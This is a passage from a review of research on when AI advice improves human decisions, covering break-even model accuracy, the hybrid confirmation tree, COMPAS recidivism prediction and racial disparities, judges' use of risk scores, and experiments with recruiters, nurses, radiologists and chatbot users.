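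The averages warrant caution. Results varied widely between experiments, and there were signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, which would make the gains over people alone look too large. Berger and colleagues pointed out in their reanalysis that few of the studies gave people outcome feedback. An average gain also doesn't show how much less accurate than its users an AI can be before it does harm, because it counts an AI that is 2 points worse than people the same as one that is 20 points worse.

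The evidence on newer systems is less favourable to weak advisers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). This time, though, people gained by a wide margin only when the AI was better than they were, and did not clearly benefit when it was worse.

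This result fits a break-even accuracy close to unaided accuracy, but it may also reflect the choice of experiments, because only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a measure of how the AI performed alone. Many generative AI tasks involve writing or making something, and their outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Errors in the automated reading are a smaller concern, because a second AI agent, from a different company's model family, checked the numbers taken from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. However, both that check and the researchers' own checks were small.

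### A fixed 70 percent or a level that follows the user

Individual experiments can test the two hypotheses more directly, because each hypothesis predicts whether a given model will help or harm. In this table, the first hypothesis is that a model helps if it is more than 70 percent accurate, and the second is that it helps if it is more accurate than the person. The dots come from *Beyond Accuracy*, and the animal photographs come from the experiment by Suresh and colleagues in which half of the advice was wrong.

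| Task | Unaided accuracy | Model accuracy | Team accuracy | Fixed 70% predicts | Unaided accuracy predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game show, undisclosed | 30% | 20% | 26% | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Game show, undisclosed | 37% | 60% | 48% | Harm | Help | Help |
| Dots, uninformative confidence scores | 57% | 66% | 67% | Harm | Help | Help |
| Dots, very informative confidence scores | 57% | 55% | 78% | Harm | Harm | Help |
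| Animal photographs | 59% | 50% | 56% | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Help | Help | Help |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Help | Harm | Help |

The fixed figure of 70 percent is wrong in three cases, each time predicting harm from a model that helped. These errors occur where people are weak at the task, because a model can be well below 70 percent accurate and still be more accurate than they are.

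Unaided accuracy predicts the results better than the fixed 70 percent figure, but it also predicts harm that did not occur, in the dot and bird tasks. In both tasks, people were good at choosing which advice to accept. In the dot task, they could use informative confidence scores to tell when the AI was likely to be right, and in the bird task they could probably judge for themselves. The bird task is the only one here where the fixed figure is right and unaided accuracy is wrong, but a 70 percent threshold does not explain why people did so much better than the AI.

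These seven results are not a representative sample, and none comes from an experiment in which people are over 90 percent accurate unaided and the model is between 70 and 90 percent accurate. In that case, a fixed 70 percent threshold would be most misleading in the other direction, because it would lead people to accept a model that makes its users less accurate. The results are consistent with a break-even accuracy that starts at people's unaided accuracy and falls when they can tell right advice from wrong.

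### Whether advice is the best use of a model

A model that passes the break-even test may still be more useful in another role. In 2026, *Beyond AI advice* compared AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and the AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

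The comparison used ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer, judgments of deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. The researchers simulated the procedure without new participants, by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had worked alone. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

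The tree did better because people who have already given an answer are reluctant to change it. They accepted 34 percent of opposing advice when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. When the AI and the first person in the tree disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong. The AIs were right much more often than wrong, so the tree gained more from accepting their right answers than it lost from accepting their mistakes.

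That balance depends on model accuracy. If everyone's errors were independent, the tree would be a majority vote between two people and the AI, and its gain over one person would be:

change in accuracy = h(1 − h)(2a − 1)

This is positive for any AI that is right more than half the time, however accurate the people are. But part of the gain comes from the second person, and a third person would be a better voter than an AI that is less accurate than people.

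In the real data, people tended to struggle with the cases that the AI got wrong, which is why the second person so often backed its mistakes. Putting the measured rates into the earlier switching formula, with 65 percent unaided accuracy, gives a break-even accuracy of 58 percent for the tree, compared with 52 percent for advice:

| AI accuracy | Change with advice | Change with the tree |
|---|---|---|
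| 55% | +0.7 points | −1.8 points |
| 70% | +4.4 points | +7.1 points |
| 85% | +8.2 points | +16.0 points |

On these figures, the tree is better when the AI is more than about 62 percent accurate, and advice is better below that. The calculation assumes that the rates are the same at every accuracy level, and there is little evidence from weak AIs to check this. Only one of the ten datasets had an AI near chance. It was a chatbot that fact-checked news headlines, and it was 52 percent accurate when the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. The tree's advantage there was 3 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −4 to 10.

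The tree also takes more staff time, because it needs a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases. People did worse in the tree than with advice if this second person was among the least accurate third of participants, and better if the second person was in the middle or top third. An organisation could therefore let junior staff make the first judgment and save its experts for the disagreements.

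A second opinion helps little when nobody is good at the task. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people did little better than chance, so asking another person to settle a disagreement was close to picking an answer at random. The tree still beat plain advice, because people followed the AI too rarely, but it did 6 points worse than advice that came with the AI's stated accuracy.

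## Recidivism prediction: lay people against risk scores

Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a hard test of AI assistance, because people and models are both right only about two times in three on the usual test cases. It is also close to real practice, since US courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial and how to sentence people.

### What a risk score predicts

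The best-known score is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it, the software takes answers to 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending, and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

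Researchers check the predictions against arrest records, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose that half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police catch 90 percent of the reoffenders in one and 60 percent in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 45 and 30 percent, even though the difference comes entirely from policing. A model trained on those records will predict more reoffending in the first neighbourhood, and it will appear accurate when tested on data from the same source. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues that much of the research on fair algorithms overlooks problems with the underlying crime data.

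Model accuracy also has a low ceiling on this task. Li and Yin's recidivism model was 62 percent accurate, whereas their models for detecting biased and toxic text reached 79 and 86 percent. Even a good recidivism model therefore has little room to outperform its users.

### Lay people match COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted recidivism better than untrained people. They wrote a short paragraph about each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal record but not race. Each of 400 online workers read 50 of these paragraphs and predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, workers learned whether they were right. They earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65 percent right. Someone with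 an accuracy of 62 percent would earn the bonus about one time in three.

Workers were asked about crimes, but their answers were marked against recorded arrests, so a worker who correctly predicted a crime that the police never solved was marked wrong.

| Who or what made the prediction | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual workers, on average | 7 facts | 62% |
| About 20 workers, pooled | 7 facts | 67% |
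| COMPAS | 137 facts | 65% |
| Simple regression | 7 facts | 67% |
| Simple regression | Age and previous convictions | 67% |

The regression figures come from the full set of 7,214 defendants, on which COMPAS was also 65 percent accurate. A more flexible model trained on the seven facts did no better than the simple regressions.

The pooled workers' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of COMPAS. Pooling helps because the other answers outweigh mistakes that only one person makes. But a judge decides alone, so the individual workers' 62 percent is the better estimate of unaided accuracy here.

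The pooled workers and COMPAS also made many of the same mistakes. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), they agreed on 69.2 percent of the defendants. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 55 percent. Together with the two accuracy figures, the agreement rate shows how the 1,000 defendants divide up:

| Who was right | Defendants |
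|---|---|
| Both | 507 |
| Only the pooled workers | 163 |
| Only COMPAS | 145 |
| Neither | 185 |

Someone who always knew which of the two predictors to believe could get 815 right. Nobody knows that, but the disagreements leave room for complementarity even when the predictors are about equally good.

### Restoring the conditions of a courtroom

The experiment had made the task easy in several ways. The paragraphs contained the two most useful facts and little else. Workers got immediate feedback, and nearly half the defendants (48 percent) were rearrested, so a person who didn't know the usual rate would come close to it by guessing "yes" half the time. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) changed each of these conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Their 645 online workers each estimated the probability of rearrest (or, in one dataset, of return to prison) for 50 defendants,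 and the researchers counted any estimate above 50 percent as a "yes".

For the Broward County defendants, they asked some workers about arrests for any crime and others about arrests for violent crime, which only 11 percent of the defendants had:

| Outcome | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Answering "no" every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
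| Violent rearrest (11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The figures with feedback use only each worker's last ten answers, to allow for learning. Removing feedback made little difference when the outcome was any rearrest, but a very large difference when the outcome was rare. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told all workers how rare it was, but only those who saw the outcome of each case used that information well. The others kept predicting far too many arrests.

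The same skill can produce very different results in groups with different rearrest rates. Suppose someone correctly identifies 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested and 60 percent of those who won't. They will be right 60 percent of the time in any group of defendants. If 480 of 1,000 defendants are rearrested, this person correctly predicts rearrest for 288 people and wrongly predicts it for 208, so 58 percent of their predictions of rearrest are right. If only 110 are rearrested, they correctly predict rearrest for 66 people and wrongly predict it for 356, so only 16 percent of those predictions are right.

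This person is 1.5 times as likely to say "yes" about someone who will be rearrested as about someone who won't. In the first group, the odds of rearrest start at 480 to 520, so a "yes" makes rearrest more likely than not. In the second, they start at 110 to 890, so the evidence would have to be at least eight times as likely for someone who will be rearrested as for someone who won't. With weaker evidence, a person gets the most answers right in that group by always saying "no".

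COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy on violent rearrest is unimpressive because it is no better than this. For rare outcomes, Lin and colleagues prefer to measure how well predictions rank defendants by risk. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

The rankings also showed how much extra information helped. In two other datasets, from users of a checklist called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), some workers saw roughly ten more risk factors, such as drinking problems and employment. Their predictions hardly improved, whereas Lin and colleagues' regression ranked people better with the extra facts. In the dataset where only 9 percent returned to prison, the half of the defendants that workers rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned, compared with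 50 percent for a random half, 74 percent for the LSI-R's riskiest half and 80 percent for the regression's.

So the score predicts better than people when bad outcomes are rare and people get no feedback, or when there are more facts than people can weigh well. Courts usually meet those conditions. Judges have long files, and they may never learn what happened to a defendant they released. However, Lin and colleagues gave their workers only relevant facts in tidy sentences, while real files also contain irrelevant and misleading information.

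A reanalysis of the original answers, *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?*, had already found that statistical models gave better probabilities than the workers, even where yes-or-no accuracy was similar. Scientific American reported in 2020 that researchers from the earlier study contested Lin and colleagues' results. The dispute still matters in law because US courts can exclude expert testimony that tells jurors only what they could work out for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) notes that several commentators cite Dressel and Farid to argue that risk instruments are no better than lay judgment.

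### Giving people the score

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested what happens when people see a score before they decide, which the results above don't show. It used 554 online workers and a model that Green and Chen built to resemble the scores courts use. Each worker read profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each would be arrested before trial or fail to appear in court. About half the workers also saw the model's estimate. The defendants were all real people whom courts had released, because nobody can know what a detained person would have done.

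Green and Chen scored each estimate with the Brier score, which for a single prediction is:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or failed to appear, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30 percent earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. People averaged 0.756 without the model's estimate and 0.786 with it, while the model alone averaged 0.807. Seeing the model's estimate moved people about 61 percent of the way from what they would otherwise have said to that estimate. For example, if unaided people put a defendant's risk at 50 percent and the model's estimate was 30 percent, people who saw the estimate would answer about 38 percent.

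A larger experiment followed. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 people judge 40 defendants each and varied how they presented the model's estimate:

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0.750 |
| Description and the model's estimate | 0.774 |
| Description first, then the model's estimate after answering | 0.782 |
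| The model's estimate, then the outcome after each case | 0.751 |
| (Model alone) | 0.803 |

Two other versions, one with an explanation and one with the model's estimate already filled in as the answer, did about as well as the plain estimate.

These gains are modest. In the sample of defendants, 32.3 percent were arrested or failed to appear. Someone who answered "30 percent" for every defendant without reading the descriptions would have had an average score of 0.781, higher than that of people who read the descriptions and saw the model's estimates. Much of the model's benefit may therefore have come from moving people's estimates closer to the overall rate, rather than from helping them tell defendants apart.

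Feedback eliminated the gain, although it had helped Lin and colleagues' workers. After seeing their first outcome, which could only be yes or no, many people started answering 0 or 100 percent. Under the Brier score, such an answer earns nothing if it turns out wrong. Lin and colleagues counted only which side of 50 percent an estimate fell on, so extreme answers did not lower their workers' scores.

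In the version that asked for an answer first, people's first answers averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the model. Seeing the model's estimates for earlier defendants had apparently taught them to make better estimates of their own. Comparing only first and final answers would therefore show a gain of 0.010, when the gain over the separate unaided group was 0.032.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, found that lay people often predict a rearrest even when they put its probability well below 50 percent. They seem to answer "yes" when they think a defendant is risky enough to worry about. This may be sensible, but it lowers accuracy when more than half the defendants are not rearrested. Participants did not anchor on the score. They spent less than ten seconds on most cases,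 so people may not have taken much care over any of these online predictions.

### Whether people could tell a good score from a bad one

Green and Chen concluded from both experiments that people cannot judge how accurate a risk score is. In *Disparate Interactions*, participants' ratings of the model were not significantly related to how well it did on the 25 defendants they saw. People who were more confident in their own predictions did slightly worse.

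The finding about the model is weaker than it sounds. Everyone saw the same model, and its average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants only because they saw different defendants. Chance would produce nearly all of that range. Averages over 25 defendants have a standard deviation of about 0.04 if the model's estimates are close to 30 percent, so among some 300 participants the highest and lowest averages should be about 0.1 above and below the mean. Participants also weren't told the outcomes, so they could hardly have known how well the model had done on their defendants.

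One group in the larger experiment saw outcomes, and its members rated the model no more accurately. But the differences they were supposed to detect were again mostly due to chance. The speed-dating experiments were a fairer test because Yin and colleagues deliberately showed people models with very different records, and people responded to the difference.

Green and Chen also checked whether people followed the model more for defendants on whom its estimate turned out more accurate. People mostly did not, and in three of the five versions of the pretrial task they followed it slightly less for those defendants. But this test, like the usual measures of over-reliance, depends on hindsight, because even a well-founded estimate scores badly when the unlikely outcome happens.

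### Differences by defendants' race

A score's error rates can differ between groups before anyone uses it. Among the Broward County defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS wrongly predicted rearrest for 45 percent of Black defendants and 24 percent of white ones. Dressel and Farid's regression on age and previous convictions produced almost the same disparity (46 and 25 percent), so the disparity can arise without a secret formula or race as an input.

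People can add a further disparity by responding to the score unevenly. In *Disparate Interactions*, when the model's estimate was higher than unaided people's, participants moved 68 percent of the way toward it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When it was lower, they moved about 60 percent of the way for both groups. The effect on the final estimates was small. The model raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and that difference was significant in only one of Green and Chen's two analyses.

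Participants also went above the model's estimate in 30 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. Race did not significantly predict this once Green and Chen controlled for other facts. Participants went higher for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. The model's estimate already reflected this history, so participants were counting it twice. Kong and colleagues build the same mistake into their theory of break-even accuracy.

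In the larger experiment, asking people to answer before they saw the model's estimate reduced the racial disparity. People's average departure from the model was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones with the plain estimate, and 0.6 points higher with the answer-first version. The racial gap in how far the model moved people's answers also shrank, from 38 percentage points to 7, but these two figures aren't strictly comparable. Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own first answer in the answer-first version, and from the average answer of a separate group in the other versions.

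### What judges do

Lay people in these studies make predictions, which are only part of a judge's decision. A judge may believe that a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing a court date and still think release is right. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, studied a task closer to a judge's by testing how machine advice affects the choice between bail and jail. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that a score could improve predictions and still make decisions worse if it leads people to care more about risk and less about everything else. In their experiment, seeing a score made lay people more sensitive to risk when they decided whom to detain.

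Evidence from courts suggests that risk scores influence judges much less than they influence online workers. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial decision since 2011. According to an analysis described in Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, the score recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90 percent of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then gradually fell back towards its earlier level. Judges in Virginia also often overrode recommendations for release, and relied on the score less over time.

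In Kentucky, one analysis found that the risk score had no effect on racial disparities, but a later one found that it increased them. In Broward County, judges penalised Black defendants more than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category, which resembles what the online workers did.

Before-and-after comparisons like Kentucky's can mix the effect of a score with the effects of other changes in the courts, so a randomized trial is better evidence. Researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal record. A single judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

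Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this design could give misleading results. The trial assumes that showing a score in one case doesn't affect how the judge handles the next. But a judge who sees scores in only half the cases might ignore them all to be consistent. The trial would then underestimate the effect of showing a score in every case.

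Another of their models pushes the other way. In it, the judge learns about the score's mistakes and follows it less as they accumulate:

chance of following the score = starting level − f(share of cases so far with a visibly wrong score)

Raji and Liu leave the function f open. If it simply passes on the share, and the judge starts out following 70 percent of the scores that contradict them, the chance settles at these levels:

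| Accuracy of the score | Shown in every case | Shown in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |

A judge who sees the score in only half the cases also sees fewer of its mistakes, and so trusts it more than they would in ordinary use. The trial would then overestimate the score's influence. Raji and Liu support their argument with mathematics and with simulations based on the Dane County data, not with new observations of judges, so it is unclear which effect is stronger in practice.

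Losing trust in this way limits the harm from a bad score but doesn't change the break-even accuracy. The protection depends on judges finding out about mistakes, and they usually can't detect a false alarm once the defendant is in jail.

### Break-even accuracy when the gap is narrow

On the original Broward County task, individuals were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. If people switch to COMPAS's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, the score should raise their accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Detecting that difference between two groups takes about 16,000 independent decisions per group, and Lin and colleagues' groups each made between 2,400 and 3,000. An experiment of ordinary size will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if COMPAS does improve accuracy by this much. Li and Yin's recidivism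 model was right 62 percent of the time, so under the same switching assumption it should leave these people's accuracy unchanged.

Lay people and COMPAS are about equally accurate, so whether the score helps depends on small differences between users. The pooled workers, who were 67 percent accurate, disagreed with COMPAS on 308 defendants, and COMPAS was right about 145 of them. A person with the same accuracy who switched to COMPAS's answer in a random half of these disagreements would lose about a percentage point, but they would gain if they were even slightly selective. If they accepted 34 percent of right opposing advice and 20 percent of wrong advice, the average rates across the ten datasets described earlier, they would correct 49 answers and spoil 33, for a gain of 1.7 points.

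Neither of Green and Chen's 2019 experiments varied the model's accuracy, unlike Kahr and colleagues' work on sentencing estimates. Green and Chen found that people's performance scores rose roughly one for one with the model's on the same prediction. This doesn't show that people would benefit fully from a better model, because both people and the model score well on defendants who behave as their records suggest, and people do so with or without help.

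The older threshold of 70 percent is hard to apply here. COMPAS's accuracy is below the threshold for any rearrest and far above it for violent rearrest, but predicting "no" for everyone is just as accurate for violent rearrest. The switching formula predicts that people who are right 60 percent of the time would gain 14.5 points from an adviser that always predicts "no", even though this adviser never identifies anyone dangerous.

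Whether that counts as help depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the earlier example with 110 violent rearrests among 1,000 defendants, the person who was right 60 percent of the time missed 44 of them and raised 356 false alarms. Predicting "no" for everyone is 89 percent accurate, but it misses all 110 and raises no false alarms. If one missed rearrest is as bad as k false alarms, the person does better than this rule when 44k + 356 is less than 110k, or when k is more than about 5.4. Researchers studying rare outcomes therefore have to choose a value for k before they can determine which models fall below break-even.

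## Testing professionals and users of language models

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Professionals might use a model better because they can recognise bad advice, or they might be harmed more by it because they start with more right answers that it could lead them to change. They might also ignore it, as judges often do with risk scores. Most of the models in these experiments gave only a number or a yes or no, whereas a language model produces prose that can include arguments for its answer.

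### Recruiters

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 CVs and decided whom to interview for a job that needed strong maths skills. The CVs came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer.

Recruiters judged the first four CVs alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, and learned the right answer after each one. The 32 CVs that counted came without feedback. One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was about 75 or 85 percent accurate, or a "perfect" one that simply reported the right answer, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The main results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

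| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Right decisions if they had always followed the AI | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per CV | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

(For accuracy, score and time, the AI columns add the estimated effect of each AI to the no-AI average.)

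Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI made recruiters less attentive and less accurate. In the theory behind the experiment, a person can either accept the AI's signal or make an effort to find the right answer. People make the effort when the signal is unclear and accept the signal when it is strong. They therefore check everything if the AI is useless and have no need to check if it is perfect, but if it is somewhere in between, they miss some of its errors. For simplicity, the theory assumes that checking always finds the right answer. These recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time when working without AI, so effort was worth much less to them than the theory assumes.

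The evidence that better AI lowered accuracy is weak. Recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85 percent accurate AI (p = 0.52, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 points less often to 4 points more often). The gap comes close to significance only on the score weighted by confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with extra controls). On that scale, a decision made with extreme confidence scores 10 if right and 1 if wrong, and hesitant decisions score 5 or 6. Being right one percentage point more often would add about 0.07 to the score, a third of the gap, so the rest probably reflects how confident recruiters were rather than whom they chose.

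According to the paper, the preregistration included both measures, but it was under embargo, so readers could not check whether it listed one as the main outcome. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, writes that the preregistration highlighted the confidence measure, but Collins had not been able to see it either.

The effect on attention is clearer, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. The recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of the CV, so they may have spent the extra time weighing the AI's advice.

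Collins objects that the recruiters, if anything, overruled the AI too often. Those with the 75 percent AI did about as well as they would have by copying it, while those with the 85 percent AI scored more than ten points below it. Even recruiters who had read that their AI was right more than 99 percent of the time overruled it on 15 percent of CVs. Collins argues that on a task like this, the firm should remove the recruiters rather than try to keep them alert. This is a strong objection on accuracy, but it doesn't settle what a firm should do when its recruiters have information the AI lacks.

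Collins also points out that the instructions differed by more than a number. According to the instructions, the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words, or the practice round, could have affected recruiters.

The 53 percent rate at which recruiters matched the weaker AI is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the AI was right on exactly 75 percent of the CVs, recruiters who matched it that rarely could reach 75.4 percent accuracy only by rejecting about 95 percent of its wrong advice and 31 percent of its right advice. Recruiters working alone would have matched more than a quarter of its mistakes by coincidence, if their errors were independent of the AI's. Either these recruiters were remarkably good at spotting errors, the AI's accuracy on these CVs differed from 75 percent, or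 the 53 percent doesn't measure simple agreement.

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI mainly to experienced recruiters. Their accuracy rose by 3.1 points with it, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but the difference between these gains is within the margin of error. Both imperfect AIs were more accurate than the recruiters, so the experiment can't show whether an AI less accurate than they were would have harmed them.

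### Nurses

Nurses can often tell from a chart that a patient is in danger, much as the drone pilots could read their gauges, so misleading advice can make their judgments much worse. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's percentage prediction that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave higher ratings to the real emergencies than to the other cases.

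The researchers wanted to see how people coped with good, mediocre and poor predictions, so they did not rely on an average. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which they wrote, reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when its predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

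The loss can exceed 100 percent because the researchers measured changes in concern as a percentage of the gap between participants' unaided ratings of emergencies and other cases. Suppose people unaided rate emergencies 3 points higher than other cases. A 100 percent loss then means that a misleading prediction moved their concern 3 points in the wrong direction, enough for them to rate an emergency like an ordinary case.

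If a system gave only these two extreme kinds of prediction, gains and losses would cancel out when somewhere between 59 and 69 percent of its predictions were of the good kind. That is close to the older 70 percent figure, perhaps by coincidence. Most real predictions fall between the extremes, and missing an emergency is worse than worrying about a stable patient.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily alone, so each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. But participants followed the misleading predictions on those same cases. Annotations made little difference when shown with a prediction, even if the annotated data contradicted it. The researchers think the predictions changed how people read the case, unlike Dell'Acqua, who blames a lack of effort. Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the results apply more to trainees than to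 experts.

### Radiologists

Qualified radiologists showed a much smaller average effect. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, which cover 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability of findings such as a rib fracture. Martin used the 15 assessments that had AI predictions, and counted an answer as right if it was on the same side of 50 percent as the average answer of five experts.

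The experiment had three designs:

- 159 radiologists read different cases with and without AI.
- 33 read each case four times, in separate sessions, with and without AI and with and without the patient's clinical history.
- 35 read 50 cases unaided, then the same cases again with AI, which mixes the effect of the AI with that of a second look.

Across all three, accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it, or about one error in 19 avoided. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better on average when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have, but not when they had the AI's predictions.

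The average gain was small, but it varied between doctors. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate alone gained about 0.7 points more from the AI than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. This fits the switching formula, in which weaker users gain more from the same model. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about 0.5 points more, presumably because they knew better when to defer. The second result was not significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

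The effect of AI assistance also depends on how certain the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues measured this most clearly in a fact-checking experiment, although their participants were lay people. They estimated how often people were right at each level of certainty the AI expressed. When the AI was nearly certain, people who saw its assessment were right less often than the AI alone. When it was unsure, its assessment added little to what people already knew. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was sure about and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining cases made almost no difference.

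Hospital records show how doctors' reliance on AI can change over a longer period. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully, and agreement alone can't distinguish the two. Patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others rejected almost none.

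### People answering questions with a chatbot

In the ChatBench dataset, online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model that replied in prose. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, keeping only cases in which the model had settled on one option. Unaided accuracy was 61 percent.

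| Language model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Both models helped people a great deal. GPT-4o alone was still significantly better than people using it, while the difference for Llama was not significant. People were somewhat selective about when to accept GPT-4o's answer. They took it in 70 percent of disagreements, and choosing it that often at random would have led to an accuracy of only about 80 percent.

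Kong and colleagues also estimated that people gave the AI's evidence 0.285 times the ideal weight. If someone has no idea of the answer and the AI is right 90 percent of the time on that question, they should be 90 percent sure of its answer. At this weight, they would be only 65 percent sure.

That may make people sound more stubborn than they were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. Workers saw only one reply, so some of their apparent distrust may have come from not knowing how reliable the AI was on that question.

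A simulation supports this interpretation for the weaker model. When a person and the AI disagreed, the researchers replaced the person's choice using a rule that picked the likelier answer, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and for this weaker model, reading the reasoning apparently helped more than knowing the model's record.

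Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so these figures are a poor guide to how much people add now. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They combined the newer model's assessments with people's measured accuracy at each level of AI certainty. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's assessments as they did to the old one's.

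Skilled people can still improve on an AI's results when the questions suit them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents that were between 30 and 80 percent accurate. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its answer. Teams with AI help did better than teams or AIs alone. They missed 3.9 percent of their chances to take a right answer from an AI, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent.

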